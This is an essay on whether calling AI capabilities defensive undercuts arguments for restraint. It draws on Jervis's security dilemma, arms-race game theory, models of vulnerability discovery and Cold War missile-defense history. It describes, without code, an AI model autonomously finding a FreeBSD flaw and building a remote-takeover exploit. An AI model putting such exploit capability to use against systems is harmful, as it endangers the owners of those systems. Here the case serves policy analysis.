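# Does calling AI capabilities defensive weaken the case for restraint?

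## What does it mean to call an AI capability defensive?

AI companies and governments often introduce a new AI capability by describing what it can protect. They might say that software that finds flaws in other software will let engineers fix them before criminals exploit them, or that software that reads hospital records will catch an outbreak early. Defensive framing means presenting a capability by its protective use, whatever else it can do. It matters to anyone who thinks AI developers should sometimes hold back, because a limit that sounds sensible when a capability is called dangerous sounds perverse when it is called protective. People disagree about whether the framing weakens the argument for holding back, and the disagreement has roots in the arms control debates of the twentieth century.

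A case from April 2026 helps show why "defensive" is hard to define. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, the source code of FreeBSD, a free operating system, in a computing environment cut off from the internet, and asked it to find a security flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that, with no human help after the initial request, the model scanned hundreds of files over several hours, found a 17-year-old flaw, and wrote a program that used it to take complete control of a server from anywhere on the internet.

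Security engineers call such a mistake a vulnerability, and they call working code that uses one to break into or damage a system an exploit. The research group Epoch AI treats finding vulnerabilities and building exploits as separate abilities, and an attacker needs both. The Anthropic researchers had asked for exploits so that they could tell which bugs were serious and report those first. Reading the code might have misled them about this bug, because a standard protection seemed likely to block any attack. They learned that it did not cover this part of the program only from the attempt to build an exploit.

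FreeBSD's maintainers can use that output to write a patch, and a criminal can use it to break into a server. Even the finished patch helps attackers, because it gives them "a roadmap to the bug" on machines whose owners have not yet installed it. The usual term for a technology that people can use for both protection and harm is dual-use.

### Four things the word can describe

"Defensive" can describe an AI capability, a particular use of it, the user, or the user's intention, and the word may fit one of these but not the others. Most people would call the FreeBSD exercise defensive, and they would probably be thinking of the researchers and their purpose.

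Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish what a system can do, which they call its raw capability potential, from who has access to it and what safeguards surround it. With some exceptions, they regard AI's raw capabilities as mostly neutral between offense and defense. For example, the pattern recognition that flags unusual behavior on a network can also help an attacker design behavior that looks normal. Someone who calls a capability defensive in this sense is therefore making the strong claim that the ability itself helps defenders more than attackers.

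Calling an AI capability defensive can be accurate. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI in cybersecurity, pairs offensive skills with defensive counterparts, and some pairs are much more alike than others. Writing security software and writing malware seem to be the same skill. Hiding inside a network and catching someone who is hiding there are closer to opposites, and a model might be much better at one of them. Corsi and colleagues add that one system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another, so calling a whole general-purpose model defensive conveys very little. It also matters how much work it would take to use a capability for harm. Under the definition of weaponization in *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a crop-monitoring model does not count as a weapon if it would need substantial retraining before it could pick out military targets, whereas the FreeBSD exploit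 was ready to run.

A particular use of an AI capability is easier to judge than the capability itself. Corsi and colleagues define defensive and offensive applications roughly by what people design or employ a system to do, so patching software is defensive and breaking into it is offensive. But a defensive use can be part of a larger offensive one. A writer in The Conversation gives the example of the German army in August 1941, which fought defensively for a while during its invasion of the Soviet Union, when its tanks needed refitting. Similarly, someone could use an AI tool to protect the servers from which they will launch an attack.

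Often "defensive" describes the people who hold the tool. *Asymmetry by Design* lays out a strategy of "differential access", in which developers steer powerful cyber capabilities toward defenders and away from attackers. Automated penetration testing, which simulates break-ins, finds the same weaknesses whoever runs it, so only the choice of customer makes it defensive. Anthropic took this course with Mythos Preview, giving the model to a limited group of technology companies and other organizations under the name Project Glasswing. On its *Project Glasswing* page, Anthropic describes the partners' "defensive security work" and promises defenders a head start, meaning time with a capability before attackers get an equivalent one. In this sense, a capability stops being defensive when a thief copies the model or a rival builds a similar one.

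*Cyberspace Operations* (2018), by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, sorts cyber missions into offensive and defensive ones solely by "the intent or objective of the issuing authority". It expressly sets aside the actions, forces and capabilities involved, which rules out the other three meanings of "defensive". A "defensive" response can take place in a foreign network without the owner's permission, and can go as far as physically destroying enemy systems. The same strike with the same tools counts as offensive if the commander had any purpose other than stopping an ongoing or imminent threat, so an outsider who sees only the strike has little basis for classifying it.

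Diplomats had the same problem at the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva in 1932, where they sought to reduce the offensive power of armies while leaving their defenses alone. According to the Auckland Star's *Land Armaments* (1932), the committee on land weapons admitted that it could not agree unanimously on the offensiveness of any weapon. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932) reported that the air commission voted down, by 22 to seven, a German resolution to class all military aviation as offensive. The commission then decided that all air armaments could serve offense to some extent, without ruling out their defensive uses. On warships, a French and a German delegate each judged ships by which country owned them. Time magazine recorded the French delegate calling Germany's "pocket battleship" definitely offensive, and the German delegate answering with the blockade that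 big ships had imposed on German ports in the First World War.

None of this makes defensive framing dishonest. Carlini and colleagues write plainly that the improvements that help the model patch vulnerabilities also help it exploit them, and that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to do either. Both abilities came with general gains in coding and reasoning. But a listener who hears about protective users and purposes may well conclude that the capability itself is protective, which is a different claim with different consequences for policy.

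### Restraint and the race

Restraint, in the broad sense, is a deliberate limit on building, speeding up, releasing or using a capability. A company or state may adopt it alone or by agreement with others. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses it only for limits on use, meaning a strategy under which the United States would not threaten the survival of rival states even if AI made that easy. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the governance researcher Matthijs Maas reserves the word for an indefinite decision not to develop a technology, or at least not to deploy it, and treats delay as something milder.

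A company or state can decide not to build an AI capability at all. Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. His list of technologies that the United States chose not to pursue includes space-based missile defenses, so a protective purpose has not always been enough to keep a project going. Calling a capability defensive bears directly on the choice to build it only if the claim is about the capability itself. If attackers could get little out of a model, much of the reason not to build it goes away. Knowing that the first customers will be hospitals settles much less, because the model will still exist after its customers change.

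Slowing down is more vulnerable to defensive arguments, because defenders lack the tool for as long as the delay lasts. Joe Carlsmith, an essayist who works at Anthropic, describes one version, "burning a lead," in which a developer who is ahead uses the margin for safety work without falling behind. Another developer might drop out of the race and accept falling behind, or many could slow down together, up to a worldwide pause. Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched, and restraint to the ability to stand still until someone has melted the slime. A defensive claim adds a pursuer behind the explorers, because standing still is also dangerous if attackers are about to get an equivalent tool.

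Developers can also limit a model's release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was one of the primary reasons Anthropic chose Project Glasswing over a general release. *Asymmetry by Design* offers developers a scale for such decisions, from promoting access to low-risk capabilities, through managed access for riskier ones, to denying the most dangerous to all but a few selected defenders. A claim about who will use a capability can support such limits as easily as oppose them, since it explains why some people should get the model now and others should wait.

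Limits on use restrict what people do with a capability but leave it available. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Claims that a capability is defensive in its use or intention bear on limits of this kind. If protective uses can be separated from harmful ones, a rule can permit patching and forbid breaking in without hindering defenders. The FreeBSD case casts some doubt on that separation, because the code the researchers used to test the bug was the same code an attacker could use to break in.

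All four kinds of limit are harder to keep when others might not keep them. In a race, rivals each speed up because they fear or expect that the others will. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries, A and B, either of which might build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The chance of human extinction is 50% if A builds it first and 60% if B does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the world that follows is some mixture of what A and B would want. When A expects B to rush, A does better by rushing too. When A expects B to hold back, A may well prefer to hold back, because rushing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Both countries rushing and both holding back are stable outcomes, and which one they get depends on what each believes about the other.

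Carlsmith's arithmetic can be extended. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to A, a world order led by A is worth 1, and the mixed order is worth *m*. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5 and joint patience 0.9*m*, so patience is better whenever *m* is above about 0.56. If A's leaders come to see their project as protective and therefore put the risk of rushing at 20% instead of 50%, rushing is worth 0.8, and patience is better only if *m* is above about 0.89. A would then prefer patience over a much narrower range of *m*, whether or not its leaders are right about the risk. Protective tools could also strengthen the case for restraint, because A has less to fear from waiting if its defenses cut the damage from a rush by B.

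### The suspicion and the reply

Critics suspect that calling a capability defensive settles the debate over restraint in advance. If people see a capability as protection, limiting it looks like disarming those it protects. Anyone who proposes a delay must then explain why hospitals and water companies should face attackers without help while the attackers ignore the limits. A rival country can reason the same way about its own hospitals. This reasoning favors speed without anyone having to argue that speed is good, and it is just as persuasive when the capability is equally suited to attack.

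*Asymmetry by Design* raises a milder form of the worry about disarmed defenders, which it calls "offensive overhang". Strict limits on release leave most defenders without the latest capabilities while leading states and large projects press ahead. If one of those projects uses its model to attack, or has it stolen, the defenders are unprepared. Schools and water utilities, which often cannot afford even basic security services, have the most to lose. This is a real drawback of restraint, but one can accept it and still want limits. The paper's remedy is to choose recipients better while keeping the strictest tier for the most dangerous capabilities.

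People who think defense supports restraint argue that governments resist limits because they fear rivals will cheat. Good defenses reduce the harm from cheating, which makes limits easier to accept. Maas mentions differential technological development, a strategy of speeding up defensive and safeguarding technologies while slowing down hazardous ones. This requires sorting technologies into the two groups, so it depends on someone applying the label "defensive" accurately. Project Glasswing fits neither side's view neatly, because Anthropic made a defensive argument while limiting the release of a model it had already built.

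Whether defensive framing weakens the case for restraint therefore comes down to four questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

- Is the claim true? This concerns the offense-defense balance, or how easy or cheap attack is compared with defense, given the technology of the time. Engineers can measure at least part of it.
- How do rivals respond? Patell and Guest stress that a threat which other governments merely perceive may drive them to extreme measures, even if the technology could never deliver it. Theorists of international relations also speak of a security dilemma, the situation in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe.
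- Does the label move opinion at home, among voters and legislators who will never look at the code?
- Does the conclusion follow? Someone could grant that a capability favors defenders and still want its developer to release it slowly, for instance because attackers would gain from it during the first few months.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a capability that really is defensive can still frighten a rival, and calling a capability defensive can win a vote even when the claim is false.

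Arguments of this kind often cite the same few capabilities, and three of them make useful test cases because they differ in how close they are to attack. Vulnerability detection, as in the FreeBSD case, is very close, because the same search serves people who want to fix a flaw and people who want to exploit it. Biosurveillance, which monitors sources such as clinic records or wastewater for early signs of an outbreak, seems the best candidate for being called defensive without qualification. Anomaly detection software learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Banks use it to catch fraud and network operators use it to catch intruders, but whether it is defensive depends heavily on whom the operator chooses to watch.

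## Can a defense make rivals race harder?

In 1903 a British army officer wrote a memo about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He argued that Britain would gain "a considerable defensive advantage" if it alone built one, and that Russia would gain "a considerable offensive advantage" if it alone did. If both built railways, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no net gain. He favored building because even that was better than letting Russia build alone, and he did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

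The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) quotes this memo in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* and remarks that the missing option strongly biased the analysis. Most later arguments about whether protective measures provoke rivals start from his article, which examines how a state's efforts to protect itself can threaten others. Householders mostly avoid this problem because they can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors. States have fewer such options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that large could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British called it an offensive weapon aimed at them, often overlooking that German colonies and trade were already at the mercy of the Royal Navy. Each side could feel threatened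 even if the other was honest about its purposes.

### Balance and distinguishability

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things, the offense-defense balance and distinguishability.

The offense-defense balance involves two questions, one about money and one about timing. The money question is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose fifty cents is enough. If one state adds $100 million of forces, its rival restores its own safety with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and so on, until the two have spent about $200 million in total. If it took $1.50 to offset each dollar, the responses would be $150 million, then $225 million, and would keep growing. The timing question is whether a state does better to strike first or to wait, given the forces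 both sides already have. Jervis expects the money question to matter most for arms races and the timing question most in a crisis.

Distinguishability is whether an outsider can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one. For Jervis, a purely defensive weapon keeps others out of your territory and cannot enter theirs. Fortresses come close, and so does Russia's choice of a wider railway gauge than its neighbors used, which made it harder to supply an invasion in either direction. Heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns are much more useful for attack, because they are best at breaking through fortifications. When outsiders can see the difference, peaceful states can recognize each other, and a state that starts buying offensive weapons gives others warning. Banning those weapons also becomes an obvious treaty for governments to sign.

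Many weapons are harder to classify. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover its advancing troops. Whether a base is offensive or defensive can also depend on its location. In the naval agreements of 1922, the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific, where strong bases would have helped it attack Japan, but it refused to discuss limits on Hawaii's defenses, which posed no threat to Japan. Jervis still thinks people can draw useful distinctions. He cites the British foreign secretary John Simon, who said that practical people could recognize cases clearly on one side or the other even without a fine line between them.

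Combining the two variables gives four situations, which Jervis calls worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell defensive forces from offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to protect what one has. | States still alarm each other, but all of them can be fairly safe at once. Jervis thinks most periods of history come closest to this. |
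| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | Peaceful states need not alarm each other, but conquest is possible, so everyone has to watch for warning signs. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy. |

Rivals act on the balance between offense and defense that they believe in, even when they are wrong about it. Europe's leaders before 1914 thought that attackers had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures, so they behaved roughly as Jervis predicts for the "doubly dangerous" world. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood this, they would have been in the safest of the four worlds.

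### A worked example

Jervis ranks the outcomes of an arms competition without saying how much better one is than another. Numbers show how much difference a defense makes. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race for a powerful new capability or hold back, and that each values the possible outcomes as follows:

- Both hold back (*H*): 4
- It races while the rival holds back (*C*, for cheating): 3
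- Both race (*R*): 2
- It holds back while the rival races (*E*, for exploited): −6

Carlsmith's two countries might each like mutual restraint best. Jervis uses the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau, to describe situations like this. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them chases a rabbit instead, the others get nothing.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. If the rival does, restraint earns a country *H* − *C* more than racing would, which is 1 here. If the rival races, restraint costs it *R* − *E*, which is 8. Restraint is therefore the better choice, or at least as good, when

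*p* × (*H* − *C*) ≥ (1 − *p*) × (*R* − *E*)

and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* ≥ (*R* − *E*) / ((*R* − *E*) + (*H* − *C*))

With these numbers, the threshold is 8/9, so each country must be about 89% sure the other will hold back before it does so itself, even though both like mutual restraint best. The threshold is this high almost entirely because of the −6. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and he illustrates this with the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program believed the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union temporarily got ahead, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe. In the terms of the example, they disagreed about the size of *E*.

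If a country builds a real defense, one that limits the damage when its rival cheats, being exploited is still its worst outcome but is now worth 1 instead of −6. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2, so the country can hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. Jervis describes the benefit as time, because a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of trouble.

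But suppose the same defense also protects its owner from retaliation. The owner can now exploit a restrained rival with little harm to itself, so *C* rises from 3 to 5. Racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, and restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*. Racing is better by exactly 1 for every value of *p*. No assurance from the rival can make restraint worthwhile, because the owner can safely exploit a rival that is certain to hold back. The game has changed from a Stag Hunt to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

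A defense can therefore reduce the harm of being cheated or raise the gain from cheating, and many real systems do both to some degree. If *E* is 1 and the other values stay the same, the threshold is 1/(5 − *C*). It is 1/2 when *C* is 3, 2/3 when *C* is 3.5, and back to the original 8/9 when *C* is 3.875. So a defense can give its owner some extra advantage over a restrained rival and still make restraint easier on balance, as long as that advantage stays small.

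German fortifications in the 1930s were an unusually clear case of the harmful effect. Churchill reported the German foreign minister as saying in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer enter, the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel differently about their foreign policies. Though defensive, the forts would leave Germany freer to act in the east. Cold War strategists had a similar worry about missile defense. They feared that a country with a good enough shield might attack first and survive a second strike from its rival's remaining nuclear weapons.

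A defense can also weaken the case for restraint by making an all-out race less painful. With *E* at 1 and *C* at 3, raising *R* from 2 to 2.5 raises the threshold from 1/2 to 3/5. In Jervis's ideal case, a state loses little when others cheat on an agreement but a lot if the agreement collapses.

The conclusion that racing is always better applies to a choice made once. If the two countries face the same choice repeatedly, and each will race forever once the other has raced, restraint can be better even with the shield. A country that races gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later round, so restraint is worthwhile if the country values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Jervis accordingly recommends breaking a large transaction into many small ones, so that neither side loses much by trusting the other at each step. That advice is harder to follow when a single capability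 might settle the competition permanently.

### When the rival cannot tell

So far each country has known its own payoffs, and the outcome has not depended on what its rival sees. Suppose country A has built a defense and country B has not. B cannot tell whether the defense is harmless, in which case A would like to hold back, or a shield, in which case A will race whatever B does.

In the most hopeful case, a harmless A is certain to hold back. If B puts the chance of a shield at *q*, it puts the chance that A holds back at 1 − *q*. B has no defense, so its threshold is still 8/9, and it holds back only if *q* is 1/9 or less. If *q* is higher, B races, and if A expects this, A races too, since it would rather have 2 than 1. Each gets 2 when they could have had 4, although A's defense was harmless and both wanted restraint.

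This estimate slightly understates the value of defenses, because a harmless defense also makes A a less tempting target. If B gains 2 instead of 3 by racing against a restrained, well-defended A, B can tolerate a *q* of up to 1/5. That still leaves little room for doubt between countries that distrust each other.

B learns nothing when A calls its defense defensive, because a country with a harmless defense and a country with a shield would both use the word. The word may even mislead the country that uses it. Jervis describes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He agreed with a senator that only countries planning an attack had reason to fear it, and the senator compared it to a law against burglary. On this reasoning, a Soviet complaint about the treaty was evidence of Soviet guilt. Jervis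 calls this a failure of empathy, in which a state assumes that others know its arms are protective and so treats their objections as proof of hostility. In the example, A sees B start to race, remembers that its own project was only ever defensive, and concludes that B was hostile all along.

B could learn more from something it can check, such as inspections. Jervis points out that these can relieve immediate worries and warn of future dangers, although they cannot guarantee that a government's intentions won't change. Sharing the defense would also help. If sharing raises B's worst outcome to 1, B's threshold falls to 1/2, and it can hold back even if it thinks there is an even chance that A has a shield. Some American defense analysts made a similar argument around 1960, saying that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. Jervis acknowledges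 that making a rival less vulnerable reduces a country's power to coerce it, and that the rival might use its new safety to behave worse.

*When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) contrasts two schools of international relations on whether governments can read each other's intentions from what they build. Defensive realists think a state may be able to signal peaceful intent through its military posture, while offensive realists think this is hopeless because an aggressor has every reason to look peaceful. If the offensive realists are right, *q* never gets very low, and B's own defenses matter much more than anything A can show it.

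### Can anyone measure the balance?

All of this assumes that somebody knows whether offense or defense has the advantage. In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy argued that scholars used the term "offense-defense balance" for so many things, from the ease of taking territory to the incentive to strike first, that it was too vague to support a theory. Keir Lieber, another political scientist, went further in 2000, arguing that the technologies he studied, including railways, tanks and nuclear weapons, had not affected war and politics as offense-defense theory predicts.

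In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann replied to the complaints about definition and measurement. They define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They treat the advantage of striking first, which Jervis had included, as a separate matter. This makes the concept much more precise, and it makes the question sound like something a military analyst could answer, at least for a particular pair of countries and border.

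Analysts have often misjudged whether weapons favor offense or defense. After the 1973 war, early studies concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of the defense. It seemed sensible for a peaceful country to buy many $20,000 missiles instead of a few half-million-dollar tanks. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis, writing five years after the war, felt unable to give a firm judgment. Experts could not settle the question even with a finished war to study, so a government's assurance that a capability is defensive deserves caution when nobody has yet used that capability in war.

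*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* challenges the suggestion in Jervis's theory that any shift toward defense is good news. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with little spending on arms. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. States do worst in between, where they spend heavily on arms to deter attacks and the wars that do occur are large. If the model is right, a defense that moves the balance only part of the way from strong offense toward strong defense could leave both states worse off. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that an advantage for offense on land may even discourage war, because it makes the outcome less certain and cautious leaders dislike that risk.

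### What happens when both sides spend more

Even a careful measurement may not hold for long, because the balance can change as the two sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that the balance is commonly stated as a ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1. Treating that ratio as fixed means assuming that $6 million would overcome $2 million, and there is often no reason to think so. In their example, a wall along half of a border is close to useless because the attacker can go around it, so doubling the money and finishing the wall much more than doubles the protection. France's fortified Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in its successful invasion in 1940.

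They apply the same idea to software with a simple model. A system contains *N* vulnerabilities. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, and any flaw that the defenders find is harmless. If the two sides search independently, each flaw the attackers find has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of being one the defenders missed. The attackers can therefore expect to end up with

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

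usable flaws, as long as neither side has found them all. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides work equally hard. When each finds one, the attackers can expect 0.9 usable flaws. The number rises to 1.6 when each side finds two, peaks at 2.5 when each finds five, falls back to 1.6 at eight, and reaches zero when both find all ten. More effort helps the attackers at first, because the two sides are likely to find different things, and helps the defenders later, because there is little left for them to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

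The same arithmetic shows when a defensive tool makes things worse. Suppose each side starts by finding two flaws. If only the defenders' tools improve, so that they find five, the expected number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss falls from 1.6 to 1. If the attackers' tools also improve, so that both sides find five, that number rises to 2.5. A developer has good reason to hold back if it believes that software is near the beginning of this curve and that attackers will soon have whatever it releases, but equally good reason to hurry if it believes that software is already past the peak. Two people who accept the model could therefore still disagree about restraint, because they may differ on where software is on the curve and how quickly attackers will catch up.

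The model favors defenders by assuming that nobody adds new flaws during the search, although programmers add them constantly, and that defenders fix a flaw everywhere as soon as they find it. But it also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which favors attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they suggest that highly optimized tools might produce more overlap than human searchers do. Attackers and defenders who use similar AI models might find many of the same flaws. How many is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure what AI tools do for each side.

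The pattern holds only if defenders can eventually cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defenses can do this, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in each other's way if there were enough to fill the sky.

### From armies to software

Jervis wrote about governments that wanted to hold territory, and he expected them to learn about one another from what they bought. He thought a state would have time to respond if its rival turned aggressive, since building offensive weapons is hard to hide and nearly always takes time. Software is much less visible, and nobody outside Anthropic could have observed the few hours of work behind the FreeBSD exploit. Immobility doesn't identify defensive software either. Military experts at an interwar disarmament conference classed weapons that could not move under their own power as purely defensive, but anyone can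 copy a program to another continent in seconds.

One of Jervis's tests does carry over. He notes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and an exploit for an unknown flaw works only until defenders learn about the flaw and install a fix. A rival could therefore learn something from whether a country publishes the flaws it finds. An agency that reports them to the software's maintainers is giving up weapons, while one that finds the same flaws with the same tools and keeps them secret is building a stockpile, even if it calls the program defensive. But outsiders can see only what an agency publishes, not how much it has kept back.

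A published fix for widely used software such as FreeBSD protects everyone who installs it, including the publishing country's rivals, whereas a fort protects only the country that built it. The American analysts had something similar in mind when they welcomed better-protected Soviet missiles. A shared patch reduces the harm each side can suffer without giving either a private shield. Rivals may still have mixed feelings, since the patch can also make exploits that their own intelligence agencies were saving useless. If one country keeps a defensive tool to itself, a rival could reasonably worry about *C* as well as *E*.

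The larger problem with borrowing the theory is that it pictures two states, while AI involves many more players. Andrew Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. Attackers need only one success, for example, but defenders design the networks that attackers have to cross. He concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will help offense or defense. The attackers include governments, criminals, activists and people hacking for fun, and the defenders include governments, large companies and small organizations. Estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by a factor of a million, which makes the ratio that Glaser and Kaufmann propose very hard to calculate. Corsi and colleagues drop the two-state picture and ask how an AI system affects society as a whole, on the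 grounds that its release affects far more people than any pair of rivals.

Criminals are not party to an agreement between governments. A ransomware gang will keep attacking even if two governments agree to hold back, so mutual restraint looks less attractive if it leaves hospitals unprotected. If this reduces *H* from 4 to 3.5 and nothing else changes, the threshold in the original example, with no defense, rises from 8/9 to 16/17, or about 94%. If *H* fell below 3, restraint would never be the better choice. This is the most serious version of the argument that defenders cannot wait, and it does not depend on a hostile government.

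However, it assumes that racing does nothing to help the criminals, which is doubtful. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that training an AI model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, so more people can do it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders build stronger models, so they usually reach new capabilities first and could use them to fix vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. But discoveries made in a race also spread, through copying, theft or deliberate release, and racing may shorten the time before criminals have something equivalent. In that case racing reduces *C* and *R* as well as *H*. If criminals reduce all four payoffs by the same amount, the threshold stays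 at 8/9, because it depends only on the differences between them. The defensive case for speed therefore depends on whether racing extends or shortens the defenders' head start. Pilz and colleagues add that a head start may not help much in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be so much easier than defense that even superior models cannot protect people.

The model fits companies less well than governments because companies mostly fear commercial losses from holding back. If a company delays an AI model and a competitor doesn't, it loses customers and investors, and making the country's water systems harder to hack won't bring them back. Good defenses can make restraint much easier for a government by raising *E*, but they may leave a company's *E* unchanged. Selling the defensive tool also brings in revenue that a restrained competitor gives up, which raises *C*. The same capability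 could therefore make a government more willing to hold back and the companies it regulates less willing.

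## What did missile defense do to the nuclear arms race?

Jervis's theory predicts the worst outcomes when a defense also protects its owner from retaliation, and Washington and Moscow argued for decades over whether missile defense did this. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires interceptors to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. Many strategists thought ABM systems made nuclear war more likely, even though few weapons sound more defensive.

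### Eighty interceptors

Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and A also has 80 interceptors that never miss. If B launches everything, the interceptors stop only 8% of the warheads, and the other 920 still ruin A. But if A attacks first and destroys 90% of B's warheads before B can launch them, the interceptors can stop 80% of the remaining 100, and only 20 get through.

The pattern holds even if half the interceptors miss. In that case, 960 warheads arrive in a full attack and 60 in a retaliation after a first strike, so the shield stops 4% of the full attack but 40% of the retaliation.

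Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's second-strike force, the weapons it could still use after a rival attacked first. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as US defense secretary, McNamara (1967) said that the United States must be able to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. He calculated that 400 American weapons, averaging more than a megaton each, would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. In the example, B's leaders could doubt their deterrent even if they don't believe A is planning an attack, because they may fear that A, in a crisis, might decide it could survive 20 warheads.

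The shield also gives B a reason to fire early. If B launches first, 920 warheads arrive, and if it waits and A strikes, 20 do. Without the shield, A's strike would still have destroyed most of B's force, but the 100 surviving warheads would have devastated A, and both sides would have known it.

Suppose B still wants 100 warheads to get through after a first strike, as they would have before A built its shield of 80 interceptors. B now needs 180 warheads to survive the strike. If A can still destroy 90% of whatever B has, B must own 1,800 warheads, so A's 80 interceptors have given B a reason to build 800 more. It would be cheaper for B to move about 90 of its existing warheads to submarines, provided A cannot track the submarines, or to put 80 interceptors around its own missiles. If each of those interceptors saves a missile carrying a single warhead, 180 warheads survive and 100 get through.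 Interceptors around B's missiles therefore help B retaliate, while identical interceptors around A's cities help A escape retaliation.

### Kosygin and McNamara

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a missile shield around Moscow, which its leaders justified on humanitarian grounds. At a London press conference in February 1967, Premier Aleksei Kosygin conceded that missile defenses might cost more than missiles, but said their purpose was "to save human lives", not to take them. A 1985 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Soviets Ride a Crooked Mile in Space*, remarked that he sounded like Ronald Reagan promoting his own shield. Kosygin's view was common in Moscow. The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023) recalls in his memoirs, *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, that an older man kept asking him, with some sarcasm, how anyone could forbid defense.

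Soviet policy was more flexible in private. In March 1966, according to Timerbaev, Moscow told its ambassador in Washington to explore a deal that would limit both ABM systems and offensive weapons. The American arms control official he approached was unenthusiastic about linking the two. Six days after Kosygin's press conference, the party newspaper Pravda reported his remarks as an offer to discuss both kinds of weapons.

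Meanwhile, American officials were working out what would happen if they built their own shield. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara predicted that the Soviet Union "would be forced to react" by adding offensive weapons, which would leave Americans no safer. In a classified discussion, he estimated that if the United States built a $10 billion system, the Soviet Union did not respond, and the United States then struck first, about 70 million Soviet citizens and only 15 million Americans would die. He argued that Soviet planners could not accept that and would rebuild their forces until they could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to expand its shield and its own missiles, and the cycle would continue for two decades.

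Johnson and McNamara made their case to Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* (Read), the American summary, reports that Kosygin blamed the trouble in the world on the unreasonable growth of offensive weapons, much more than on ABMs. McNamara said he wanted limits on both. Kosygin was still "shocked" by an earlier speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and he complained of a commercial approach. Johnson asked repeatedly when and where talks could begin. Kosygin replied that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first, and they set no date.

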